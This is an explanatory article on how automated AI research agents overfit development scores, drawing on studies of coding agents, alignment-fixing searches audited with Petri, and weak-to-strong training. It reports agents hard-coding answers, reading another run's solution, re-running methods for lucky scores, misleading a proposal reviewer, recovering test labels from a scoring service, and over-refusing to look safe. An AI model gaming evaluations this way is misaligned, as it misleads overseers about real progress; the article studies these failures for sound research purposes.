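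In the rebuilding test, fresh agents received prompts of up to 128 tokens and no validation data, with instructions to ignore any mention of such data. They could not rebuild any of the 38 overfitted models to within 5% of its validation score. They also failed on six of the other 64, so the test caught every case of overfitting, with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

This was a fairly easy test to pass, because a model that gains its advantage by training on the validation examples will lose it when a fresh agent doesn't have them. Bertran and colleagues say they didn't try to reproduce subtler kinds of overuse, such as an agent slowly adapting its recipe to hundreds of exact scores. They also changed the instructions and the agents' access together, so the experiment can't show how the agents would behave with neutral instructions and an open validation set. But agents trained on the validation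 data even on the three tasks where only the instructions and access changed, so the smaller validation sets weren't necessary to cause this.

False alarms would matter more in a search where overfitting is rare. If overfitting affected 20 of 1,000 improvements and the test had the same error rates, the test would catch all 20 but also flag about 92 sound models, so fewer than one alarm in five would be correct. The three failures under ordinary conditions are consistent with a false-alarm rate of this size, since those searches showed no overfitting.

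### What rebuilding adds to a holdout curve

A holdout curve shows that a gap has opened, and rebuilding the model helps explain why. The original and rebuilt models are tested on the same development questions, so the drop in score can't come from one question set being harder than another. Rebuilding also needs no extra questions and doesn't use up a sealed holdout.

In the peaked history from the honesty example, the development score rose from 65 to 80 while the far score fell from 60 to 50. If a fresh agent rebuilds the final recipe from a short prompt and the new model also scores about 80 on the development set, the gain comes from the recipe rather than from one particular trained model. Harmful specialisation is then a more likely reason for the far decline. If the rebuilt model scores only 66, the original may have memorised development questions or had a lucky training run. The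 short prompt may also have left out something important, so the developer should try a longer one before concluding that the search is at fault.

Rebuilding is a poor test for selection inflation. Identifying which of 150 recipes had the highest score takes only about seven bits, which fits in any short prompt. If the winning recipe happens to suit the 200 development questions, a model rebuilt from it will probably suit them too. Rebuilding removes only the luck that came from the training run, so the developer still needs a near holdout to detect the rest.

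Honesty recipes may also be harder to shorten than the recipes in these experiments, because they can include thousands of training examples written by the agent. A prompt would have to describe how to write such examples. If the rebuilt recipe failed, the developer should check whether the original examples were close copies of the development questions.

### Two coding agents and a visible answer key

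Agents can also overfit without training on the validation data. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) uses a task from an app that checks how well people have memorised the Quran. The program receives a speech-recognition transcript, identifies the verses and splits the text by verse. It should reject recordings that aren't recitation. The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.0.

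Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour. The initial study had no holdout. The agents improved their programs on all 258 recordings, and the failure report included the correct verses. Codex reached an average error of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078, which looks like a tenfold advantage for Codex.

Much of this advantage came from memorisation. Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program also matched a particular garbled transcript to its answer. All six runs had found the same general method. Codex was only modestly ahead when Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, and it gained most of its lead later.

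For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues set aside 107 recordings as a test set and left 151 for the agents to use. They removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the test set and isolated each run more carefully. Before starting, they wrote down three hypotheses:

- Codex would have a much larger gap between training and test error than Claude Code.
- Codex's lead would shrink or reverse on the test set.
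- Both agents would still do far better than the program that rejects everything.

The gap below is test error minus training error, so a positive number means that the program did worse on the test recordings.

| Run | Experiments | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| Claude Code 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.055 |
| Claude Code 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.064 |
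| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.543 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.071 |

Askarbekuly and colleagues consider the hypothesis about the gap confirmed because Codex's average gap was 4.5 times as large (0.231 compared with 0.052). But almost all of the difference comes from one recording. The test set had only two recordings that weren't recitation, and Codex's second run failed to reject one of them, which added 0.5 to that run's error. Without the rejection errors, the average gaps are 0.065 and 0.052. That difference is small, and each agent had only three runs, so the evidence for a much larger gap is weak.

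They call the hypothesis about Codex's lead half-confirmed. The large advantage disappeared from the full test score, where Codex's average error was higher than Claude Code's (0.251 compared with 0.121), but Codex was still better without the rejection errors (0.085 compared with 0.121). The remaining hypothesis held in every run, with test errors 3.4 to 25 times lower than 2.0.

Here too, a wider gap didn't mean a worse program. Claude Code's first run and Codex's third had almost the same test error, although Codex's gap was twice as large. Codex's second run stopped after eight experiments with a training error of 0.045. Excluding the missed rejection, its test error was 0.088, about the same as in the two Codex runs that reduced training error to 0.008. Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that the extra optimisation was wasted but harmless.

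A gap of zero between test and training error may be the wrong baseline. In each of three exploratory runs with another coding tool, Cursor, the test error was 0.06 to 0.08 lower than the training error. The researchers attribute this to stopping early, which could explain a small gap but not a clearly negative one. The training recordings may have been slightly harder, partly because the researchers deliberately put some awkwardly labelled ones in that set. If so, the other agents' gaps understate how closely their programs fitted the training recordings.

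No program in the second study contained memorised verse numbers. The researchers made four changes at once, so it is unclear which was responsible, but hiding the answers and testing on new recordings both made memorisation much less useful. In an early attempt, the runs were not fully separated, and a Codex run read Claude Code's unfinished solution through the shared version-control history. The researchers discarded that run and another in which the test file was visible, then gave every new run a fresh copy of the project without the test data.

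This study's holdout is a near one, like those of Bertran and colleagues. All the recordings came from the same app and went through the same speech-recognition system. The researchers split the data by recording, so the same person could appear in both parts. A program that had adapted to this system's typical mistakes would do well on the test recordings too. Transcripts from a different speech-recognition system would make a more distant holdout, but neither study tested the agents' work on data from a new source.

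Askarbekuly and colleagues scored only the final programs on the test recordings, so their claim that the later optimisation was harmless rests on comparing separate runs. Test error could still have fallen and then risen again within a run. They published the transcripts, the labels and the history of every run, with each experiment saved separately, so anyone could score the successive best programs and plot how test error changed during each run without running the agents again.

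## Plateaus on behavioural audits in automated alignment research

The agents in those experiments faced new examples from a familiar source. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, also tested agents' methods on unfamiliar benchmarks and in open-ended conversations. (This study, done through Anthropic's fellowship programme, was introduced earlier under a slightly different title.) Agents worked on ten safety problems. For two of them, the researchers also audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard, which is perhaps the closest published equivalent of a far-holdout curve. The audit scores hardly improved above the middle of the leaderboard.

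### Ten searches and two kinds of hidden test

In each search, agents tried to fix one alignment failure in one open-weight model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel until progress stopped or 48 hours had passed. In each iteration, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the model, and the agent posted the result and code so the other four could build on them.

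Before each training run, another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or took training answers from Claude or any larger model, so an agent couldn't succeed by making the small model copy a better-behaved one. The agents knew the names of the development benchmarks and the small model's starting score on each, but never saw a test question. They were told in their briefing that the methods would be retested on a hidden benchmark, but not which one.

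| Failure | Methods proposed | Best development score | What is new in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (lying under pressure) | 163 | 82% | A dataset with other incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | Another family of disguises and another grader |
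| Sycophancy (giving in to the user's beliefs) | 221 | 26% | A dataset with repeated pushback |
| Hallucination (claims that the source doesn't support) | 200 | 40% | Checking summaries for errors |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Science questions |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) | 44 | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
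| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Unseen games from a development benchmark |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | A regulation left out of a development benchmark |

Eight of the ten hidden benchmarks are far holdouts, and the last two are closer to near ones. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods had no effect on the hidden benchmarks. The searches clearly achieved something, but one comparison per search can't show whether an earlier method would have done better.

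Petri, an open-source auditing tool, provides a more distant test. An auditor model invents a new scenario, in a different format from the benchmarks, and talks to the model under test to try to provoke the same kind of failure that the benchmarks measure. A judge model rates the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles.

Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark, not Petri, to choose methods in these ten searches. Models trained with the chosen methods were safer than the untrained models at nearly every conversation length tested (one, three and five turns). The improvement also appeared when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

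### A score that depends on the weakest benchmark

Each search had three to five development scores, some of them from different parts of one benchmark. The evaluator converted each score to headroom closed and combined them with a geometric mean:

development score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ)^(1/m)

Here cᵢ is the headroom closed on benchmark i, and m is the number of benchmarks. If any cᵢ is zero or negative, the development score is 0. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks scores 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. This makes it hard to get a high score by fitting a single benchmark.

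The evaluator also tested general ability (general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following) and disqualified a method if its 95% interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the untrained model's. With about 200 to 300 questions per test, this catches only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

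### Running the same method again for luck

Under the study's rules, retraining an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score counted as cheating. After the searches, Chen and colleagues used Claude models to check the agents' full records, including their reasoning, for this and other violations.

Cheating was confirmed in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent had re-run an unchanged method. In ten, it had written training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approves proposals (some cases fall into more than one category). Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of an already effective method, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. The monitor may have missed some cases, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such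 attempts in its reasoning.

In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact reports the same habit in its own runs. Fleets of four to six Claude agents submitted a couple of hundred findings per run and saw each finding's score on a leaderboard. In one run, an agent decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row. In another, where a language model graded a blog post, all the agents ended up resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher grade. Because the agents saw every result, the scoring tests were a development set in the terms used here, although Arcadia calls them held-out.

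Re-running a method in the hope of a luckier score would produce a false plateau on a far holdout, because the best development score would rise while the models stayed the same. This practice seems too rare, at 26 cases in 1,601, to explain much of what the audits found.

### Audit scores by leaderboard rank

For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues ranked every method that had passed the ability checks and had a development score above 0. They took four methods from each ranking: one from the bottom, one from the 10th percentile, one from near the middle (the 54th percentile for deception), and the winner, which they had already chosen for their main results. Each method went through 100 three-turn audits. The table also gives the audit scores as headroom closed, where 1 is a perfect score.

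| Method | Deception audit | Headroom closed | Prompt-injection audit | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 0% | 8.7 | 0% |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | −9% | 7.8 | 12% |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 8% | 5.6 | 40% |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 32% | 2.5 | 81% |
| Winner | 5.7 | 28% | 2.1 | 86% |

Lower audit scores indicate safer behaviour. On prompt injection, the middle method improved by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. On deception, the middle method did slightly better than the winner. According to the study's main text, Petri scores improve as development scores rise. This is true up to the middle of the leaderboard but poorly supported above it.

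The horizontal axis is rank, not time, so the results don't show that the first half of a search brings nearly all the benefit, or that stopping halfway would have lost nothing. On average across the ten searches, the best development score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run, but there are no audit scores to plot alongside it.

Four methods per failure are also too few to establish a shape. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, they can't distinguish a true plateau from improvement that continues too slowly for the experiment to detect. The 95% intervals for deception were 5.42 ± 0.64 for the middle method and 5.65 ± 0.61 for the winner. The interval for the difference is

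0.23 ± √(0.64² + 0.61²) = 0.23 ± 0.88

The winner could be anywhere from about 0.7 points safer than the middle method to 1.1 points less safe. The true difference would need to be about 1.3 points for the audits to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Narrowing the interval to ±0.3 points would take about 870 audits of each method, and even that interval would not account for random variation between training runs.

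Chen and colleagues picked the winner for its score on the hidden benchmark, which also gave it an advantage over an ordinary method from the top of the leaderboard. Its failure to beat the middle method on deception is therefore a little more surprising.

The two audits plateaued at very different scores. On prompt injection, the middle method was already within 1.5 points of a perfect score, and the winning method closed about a quarter of the remaining gap. Some of that flattening may come from scores nearing the maximum. That can't explain the plateau on deception, where there were more than four points left to gain.

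The lowest-ranked deception method on the leaderboard had improved every development score at least slightly, but its audit score was 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5. Chen and colleagues call this a significant regression and warn that a barely positive development score isn't evidence of greater safety.

### Why the audit scores might level off

Chen and colleagues leave the cause of the plateau as an open question and offer three possible explanations: a limit in the development benchmarks, a limit in the models and training budget, and steady logarithmic returns. They haven't run experiments that would distinguish between these explanations, so the experiments in this section are proposals.

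Audit results may plateau because of the development benchmarks. Once a method scores well on them, further gains might come from details that have no bearing on an open-ended conversation. This is especially plausible for deception, because its three development scores all come from one benchmark, MASK, while the prompt-injection scores come from two. The deception winner closed much less of the audit headroom than the prompt-injection winner, which fits this explanation, but the two searches also used different models and tackled different problems. A developer could test the explanation by running several new deception searches with the same model and training time, half using only the three MASK scores and half adding benchmarks from other sources. If the wider set produced winners that were clearly safer under audit, the original benchmarks were limiting the search.

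Another possibility is that the models are too small, or the training too short, for the top methods to do better without damaging other abilities. Chen and colleagues could test this without a new search. They have already applied the winning deception method to Gemma-2-9B, a model 4.5 times as large as the original. Applying the middle method to it as well would show whether the winner pulls ahead on a larger model. Training with both methods for several hours instead of 30 minutes would show whether it pulls ahead with more training.

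The developer could test what the small model can achieve by having the agents search directly for methods that lower the Petri audit score, with the same model and 30-minute limit. The developer would then check the winning method with fresh scenarios and a different auditor and judge. If the deception score fell from 5.4 to 3, that would show the model could improve further than it did in the search on MASK. If it stayed near 5.4, the model or the time limit would be a likelier cause of the plateau, although the agents might just have failed to find a good method.

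The returns could also be logarithmic, in which case they never level off:

audit improvement = a + b × log₂(development score)

Suppose that b is 1, so each doubling of the development score improves the audit by one point. Going from 5% to 40% takes three doublings and gains three points. Going from 40% to 80% takes one doubling and gains one point, so the curve appears to flatten on an ordinary axis. To distinguish logarithmic returns from a limit, a developer could audit perhaps 20 existing methods, with development scores spread evenly from 5% to 80% on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on that scale would suggest logarithmic returns, while a line that flattens would suggest a limit. The agents posted a code snapshot with each result, so the developer could do this without running another search.

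For a developer already at 80%, a logarithmic curve and a plateau have nearly the same consequence. A perfect development score is only a third of a doubling away, so reaching it would improve the audit by just 0.3 points on the logarithmic curve. The distinction matters more for sycophancy, where the best score is 26% and could still almost double twice.

Part of the winner's lead over the middle method may be selection inflation, because the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Part may also be real gains that don't transfer. The study can't separate these explanations for most failures because it has no near holdout for them. Retraining both methods and scoring them on fresh questions from the development benchmarks would separate the two.

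The audit's scoring rule might also hide progress, because the judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. If a model has a 70% chance of lying in each turn, independent of the other turns, 97% of three-turn conversations will contain a lie. If the chance falls to 50%, 88% still will. A large improvement can therefore look small until lying becomes fairly rare. Comparing the middle method and the winner in one-turn audits would show whether the scoring rule is hiding progress on deception.

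### Searching on the audit itself

Chen and colleagues did run searches directly on Petri, but with other, much larger models. Twelve agents worked for seven days on GLM-4-32B, and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B, trying to fix ten failures at once. The ten included deception but not prompt injection. Each submitted model went through 548 adversarial conversations. The score was

score = (failures improved / 10) × geometric mean of headroom closed on those failures

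Because of the multiplier, a method that fixes only one or two failures cannot score well. In this experiment the horizontal axis is time, and the audit is the development set.

| Time searched | GLM-4-32B, best score | Qwen2.5-72B, best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

Both searches levelled off. The best GLM model came 15 hours before the end, and the 41 submissions after it were no better. The best Qwen model came 80 hours before the end, with 112 submissions after it.

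These curves show only methods that passed a set of checks, including one for over-refusal (declining harmless requests). Refusing more is the easiest way to look safe, since a model that declines everything rarely says anything harmful, so the judge also rated unnecessary refusals from 1 to 10. A method failed this check if its 95% interval lay entirely above the untrained model's interval.

Without the over-refusal check, the scores would have been much higher. One GLM submission scored 48.0 and beat the eventual winner on nine of the ten failures. On deception, it closed 48.6% of the headroom, against the winner's 22.9%. But its over-refusal rating was 1.87, above the limit of 1.02. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 GLM rejections and 84 of the 90 Qwen rejections. All 12 rejected Qwen submissions that outscored the winner had failed the over-refusal check, and some had also failed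 a mathematics test.

The audit plateau here therefore depends on how much helpfulness the developer is willing to give up. The models could score better, but the agents didn't find a way to improve the score without making them less helpful. Chen and colleagues note that a better method may exist, and that 21.6 is only the score the search had reached when it ended after seven days.

Even the winners probably refused slightly more than the untrained models. The GLM winner's over-refusal rating was 1.047, compared with 1.011 before training, and the lower end of its interval was right at the limit. The Qwen winner passed by 0.001. Selection affects a pass-or-fail check much as it affects a score, because a long search is likely to find methods that barely pass, some of them by luck.

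These searches lend some support to the idea that the reachable level of safety is limited, but they don't settle the question for the small models, because they involved different models, failures and training budgets. They also have no far holdout, because the agents were optimizing the audit. The same is true of a third search, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, that search closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model.

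### Searches on a single benchmark

If the choice of development benchmarks limits how far gains generalise, using only one should limit them further. Chen and colleagues tested this by running a prompt-injection search on Open Prompt Injection alone, then retraining the winning method and scoring it on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Role in this search | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Development set | 70.9% |
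| Tensor Trust, extraction attacks | Unseen | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking attacks | Unseen | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | Unseen | 69.4% |

They conclude that the method was specific to the surface of one benchmark. The Tensor Trust results support this, but the method kept almost all of its gain on InjecAgent, which tests models that use tools and is the main study's hidden benchmark for prompt injection. The InjecAgent result appears only in the accompanying chart, not in the text.

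A developer whose only far holdout was InjecAgent would have concluded that a single benchmark was enough, while one using only Tensor Trust would have concluded that nothing had transferred. The results may differ because Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent both hide instructions in material the model has to process, whereas Tensor Trust's attacks come from players of an online game who try to break each other's prompts. Since this was a single search, the pattern might not recur, but it is a good reason to use several far holdouts and report them separately.

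Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark. Together the teams proposed 1,188 methods and scored 453 of them. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on its team's benchmark in the HarmBench team, 24.2% in the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% in the StrongREJECT team. For each team's winning method, the average change on three unseen scores was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

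That average is hard to interpret because it mixes two kinds of test. According to a caption in Chen and colleagues' web version, two of the three unseen scores measure resistance to jailbreaks, and the third checks for over-refusal. A model that refuses more of everything could improve on the first two and get worse on the third, leaving the average near zero. But Chen and colleagues report that one unseen score rose and two fell, so at least one jailbreak score must have fallen. Their conclusion that the gains didn't transfer reliably therefore still seems right.

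Over-refusal was also an easy way to raise the score on a single benchmark. On HarmBench, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%. Over-refusal would also do well on a far holdout made up only of harmful requests, so the holdout score could rise along with the development score. The developer needs harmless requests in the far tests to detect over-refusal.

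Chen and colleagues recommend searching on as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to predict which ones will produce gains that generalise. After its earlier study of weak supervision, Anthropic also called for metrics that agents can optimise without overfitting. However, the winning methods from single-benchmark searches did not go through Petri audits, so there is no direct evidence that adding benchmarks would change the audit plateau.

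### A higher development score with a worse audit

Most agents settled on familiar methods. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. To see whether more original methods would do better, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy and power-seeking searches with a novelty filter. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the literature and rated how surprising each proposal was, and only those rated above 60 out of 100 went on to training.

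| Search | Development score, ordinary | Development score, with filter | Petri audit of the filtered winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 23% | 34% | Less safe than the ordinary winner, barely safer than no training |
| Power seeking | 41% | 41% | Much safer than the ordinary winner |

The development score would not have identified the safer method for either sycophancy or power seeking. On sycophancy, the method with the higher development score did worse on the far test. On power seeking, two methods with the same development score had very different far-test scores.

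There was only one filtered search per failure, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of novelty itself. The ordinary sycophancy search later reached 26%. When Chen and colleagues repeated sycophancy searches, the results ranged from 17% to 29% and varied more within conditions than between them, so a lead of 11 points could easily be chance.

The geometric mean makes such swings more likely. The best ordinary sycophancy method closed about 68% and 33% of the headroom on two benchmarks. Its combined score was 23% to 26%, so it must have closed only about 6% to 8% on the third. If the untrained model scored 50% on a 200-question test, 8% of the headroom would be eight questions. Eight more lucky answers would double that figure and raise the combined score from 26% to about 33%, with no reason to expect a better audit.

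## When a rising holdout score is misleading

In the filtered sycophancy search, the far test exposed a problem that the development score had hidden. But a far test's score can also rise along with the development score when the method hasn't solved the problem the developer cares about. This happens when the same shortcut works on both tests, as refusing everything does when both contain only harmful requests. It also happens when the agent gets information about the holdout from the holdout scores. Both problems occurred in Anthropic's study of nine agents and a weak teacher, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues.

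### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying this with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They train the small model on correct answers, let it label new examples, and then train a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model might copy the mistakes, but if it already understands the task from its earlier training, the flawed labels may be enough to bring out that understanding.

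Their measure of success is *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The student is the strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative number. PGR resembles headroom closed, but it measures progress toward the ceiling instead of a perfect score. Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap when they trained GPT-4 on a GPT-2-level model's labels for language tasks. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

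Wen and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The three tasks they built were judging which of two chat replies people prefer, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. The agents had no correct labels. They submitted predictions to a remote service, which returned a PGR. The main search used the chat task. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on it and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

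### A test set that became a validation set

The chat test combined unseen examples from the two training datasets (a near holdout) with examples from two other datasets (a far holdout) in a single score. The agents saw that score and could submit as often as they liked, which makes it a development score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "our test set is a validation set with an OOD split" (OOD means out-of-distribution). They also write that the agents' methods generalise well to the held-out chat data, but their evidence for this is the score that guided the search.

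Merging the two parts matters most in the middle of the search. If the score was a plain average and neither part went above 1, a final score of 0.97 means each part reached at least 0.94. But a score of 0.60 halfway through could mean 0.60 on both parts, or 0.95 on the familiar examples and 0.25 on the others, and separate curves would have shown which.

Unlimited submissions also let the agents raise their scores by chance. In the most extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, used the one that scored best to train the next generation, and repeated the process. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the teacher and the ceiling are 20 points apart, the standard deviation in PGR is 0.10. The best of ten equally good runs should then score about 0.15 above their average. Including unfamiliar examples in the score doesn't prevent this,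 because the agent selects the best run using that same score. Some agents also used the scoring service to recover a few of the test labels.

According to Wen and colleagues, limiting the number of submissions suppressed these tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of searching. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the tricks.

Burns and colleagues, the human researchers who invented the task, faced a similar temptation. They acknowledge in a footnote that they checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development. But they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of their language tasks for the whole project, so a method tuned to the smaller models and the other tasks still had to work on a new model and a new task. The nine agents' search had no such held-out tasks or models within the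 chat task.

### Shortcuts that also work on the harder test

The researchers chose chat for the main search because the agents had found ways to do the other two tasks without learning anything from the teacher. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the strong model always choose it. In coding, an agent worked out how to group the solutions by the language model that had written them, and which groups contained more correct solutions. Agents also ran the programs against tests to find out which were correct. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

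Both tasks had an out-of-distribution test, but Wen and colleagues report that high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on it too. They give no figures, so it's hard to say how much of the gain carried over. But a developer who trusted the out-of-distribution score would have mistaken these shortcuts for real progress.

In the coding case, the familiar test used easy to medium problems from the TACO collection, and the out-of-distribution test used harder problems from the same collection. Presumably the same language models wrote the solutions to both. The researchers had balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so an agent couldn't predict the label from how hard the problem was. It could still use the authorship of the solutions as a shortcut.

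An invented example shows how this produces a rising curve. Suppose two models, A and B, each wrote half of the solutions. A's solutions are correct 75% of the time on the familiar problems and 70% on the harder ones, while B's are correct 25% and 30% of the time. In a new dataset, both models are correct half the time. The agent's method approves the solutions it classifies as A's and rejects the rest. As the search goes on and the method gets better at telling the two models apart, its accuracy rises toward 75% on the familiar problems and 70% on the harder ones, but stays at 50% on the new dataset.

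| Authors identified correctly | Accuracy, familiar problems | Accuracy, harder problems | Accuracy, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 66% | 50% |
| 100% | 75% | 70% | 50% |

The score on the harder problems rises at every step. The transfer slope is 20/25, or 0.8, which looks like almost complete transfer, but only the last column shows that the method never checks whether a program works.

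The mathematics case is more troubling, because its out-of-distribution problems did come from another source, the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The shortcut was to choose the most common answer, and it probably still worked on these problems because it depends on the answers and not on the problems. When language models attempt the same problem several times, their correct answers agree, while their mistakes tend to differ. New problems don't change that if language models still write the attempts. The method counted as a shortcut because the study was about learning from a weak teacher and the method ignored the teacher, although choosing the most common answer is otherwise a sensible way to do mathematics.

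### What a new dataset adds

A new dataset exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested how often this happens in question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They measured how much each of several models trained on one dataset, SQuAD, relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing words close to the question's words in the passage. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, then compared the model's accuracy on the two groups.

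They then ranked the same models by their scores on five other datasets and compared these rankings with the ranking by shortcut reliance. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the models with the best scores relied on shortcuts least.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Rank correlation with avoiding shortcuts |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD's own validation questions | 0.70 |
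| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

TriviaQA, the fifth of the other datasets, had the highest correlation, above 0.8. SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, which are far holdouts, were much worse at exposing shortcuts than unseen questions from the original source. Although NewsQA had a high correlation overall, picking the top model on either NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could lead to one that depended on shortcuts 23% more than the best choice.

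When Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on the other datasets, the new models learned the same types of shortcut, which suggests that the datasets share them. If so, a model that relies more on a shortcut can also score higher on the distant holdout. The study covers only five shortcuts and a limited set of models, so the exact correlations may not hold elsewhere, but the warning about distant holdouts still seems sound.

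A far test can miss a misleading pattern that also appears in its own data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. It would also do well on new X-rays from a second hospital if doctors there took many of their images after inserting the tube. A better test would use patients with collapsed lungs who had no tube yet. Salaudeen and colleagues, whose audit of benchmarks came up earlier, suggest looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change the misleading pattern without anyone designing a test around it.

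A developer who suspects a particular shortcut may be able to check for it with the existing holdout, by dividing it as Štefánik and colleagues divided SQuAD and plotting a separate curve for each part. In the invented coding example, the shortcut gives the right verdict on A's correct solutions and B's incorrect ones. During the search, accuracy rises from 50% to 100% on those solutions and falls from 50% to 0% on all the others, but the combined curve shows only a steady rise.

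It is hard to know which shortcut to suspect. None of the researchers in the weak-to-strong study predicted the tricks their agents found. Someone therefore has to read the winning methods, and shortcuts are common enough among them to justify the effort. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to AI research tasks, each the best of three attempts by a model at a task. Sixteen (6.3%) exploited something specific to the evaluation, and at most three were judged novel.

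Code length is a poor guide to which methods need reading. Wen and colleagues worried that agents would pile up tricks that suit only one dataset, so they tracked how complicated the methods became. Complexity rose with PGR at first, then stayed about the same while PGR kept rising, which is mildly reassuring on that point. But a rule that picks the most common answer takes only a line or two, and keeping the luckiest of many seeds adds no code to the method.

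### Transfer results from the end of the search

The stronger check in the study was the transfer test, in which the researchers applied two methods found on chat data to mathematics and coding. Tricks specific to the chat data would have been of little use there. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, though Anthropic points out that 0.47 is still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved.

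The researchers allowed themselves to adjust settings such as the learning rate for the new tasks, but not to add or remove parts of a method. If they used scores on the new tests to guide those adjustments, selection slightly inflated the transfer scores, but this can hardly explain a jump from about 0.2 to 0.94.

The proposed explanation for the runner-up's failure on coding is that the method relies heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, which Wen and colleagues found to be much weaker on code than on mathematics. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, but it can be tested. The same method should work on coding with a strong model whose untrained predictions about code are good. If it still fails, there must be another cause. Methods that agents didn't invent can also produce a negative PGR. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*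 (2025) reports that ordinary training on weak labels left the strong model worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image.

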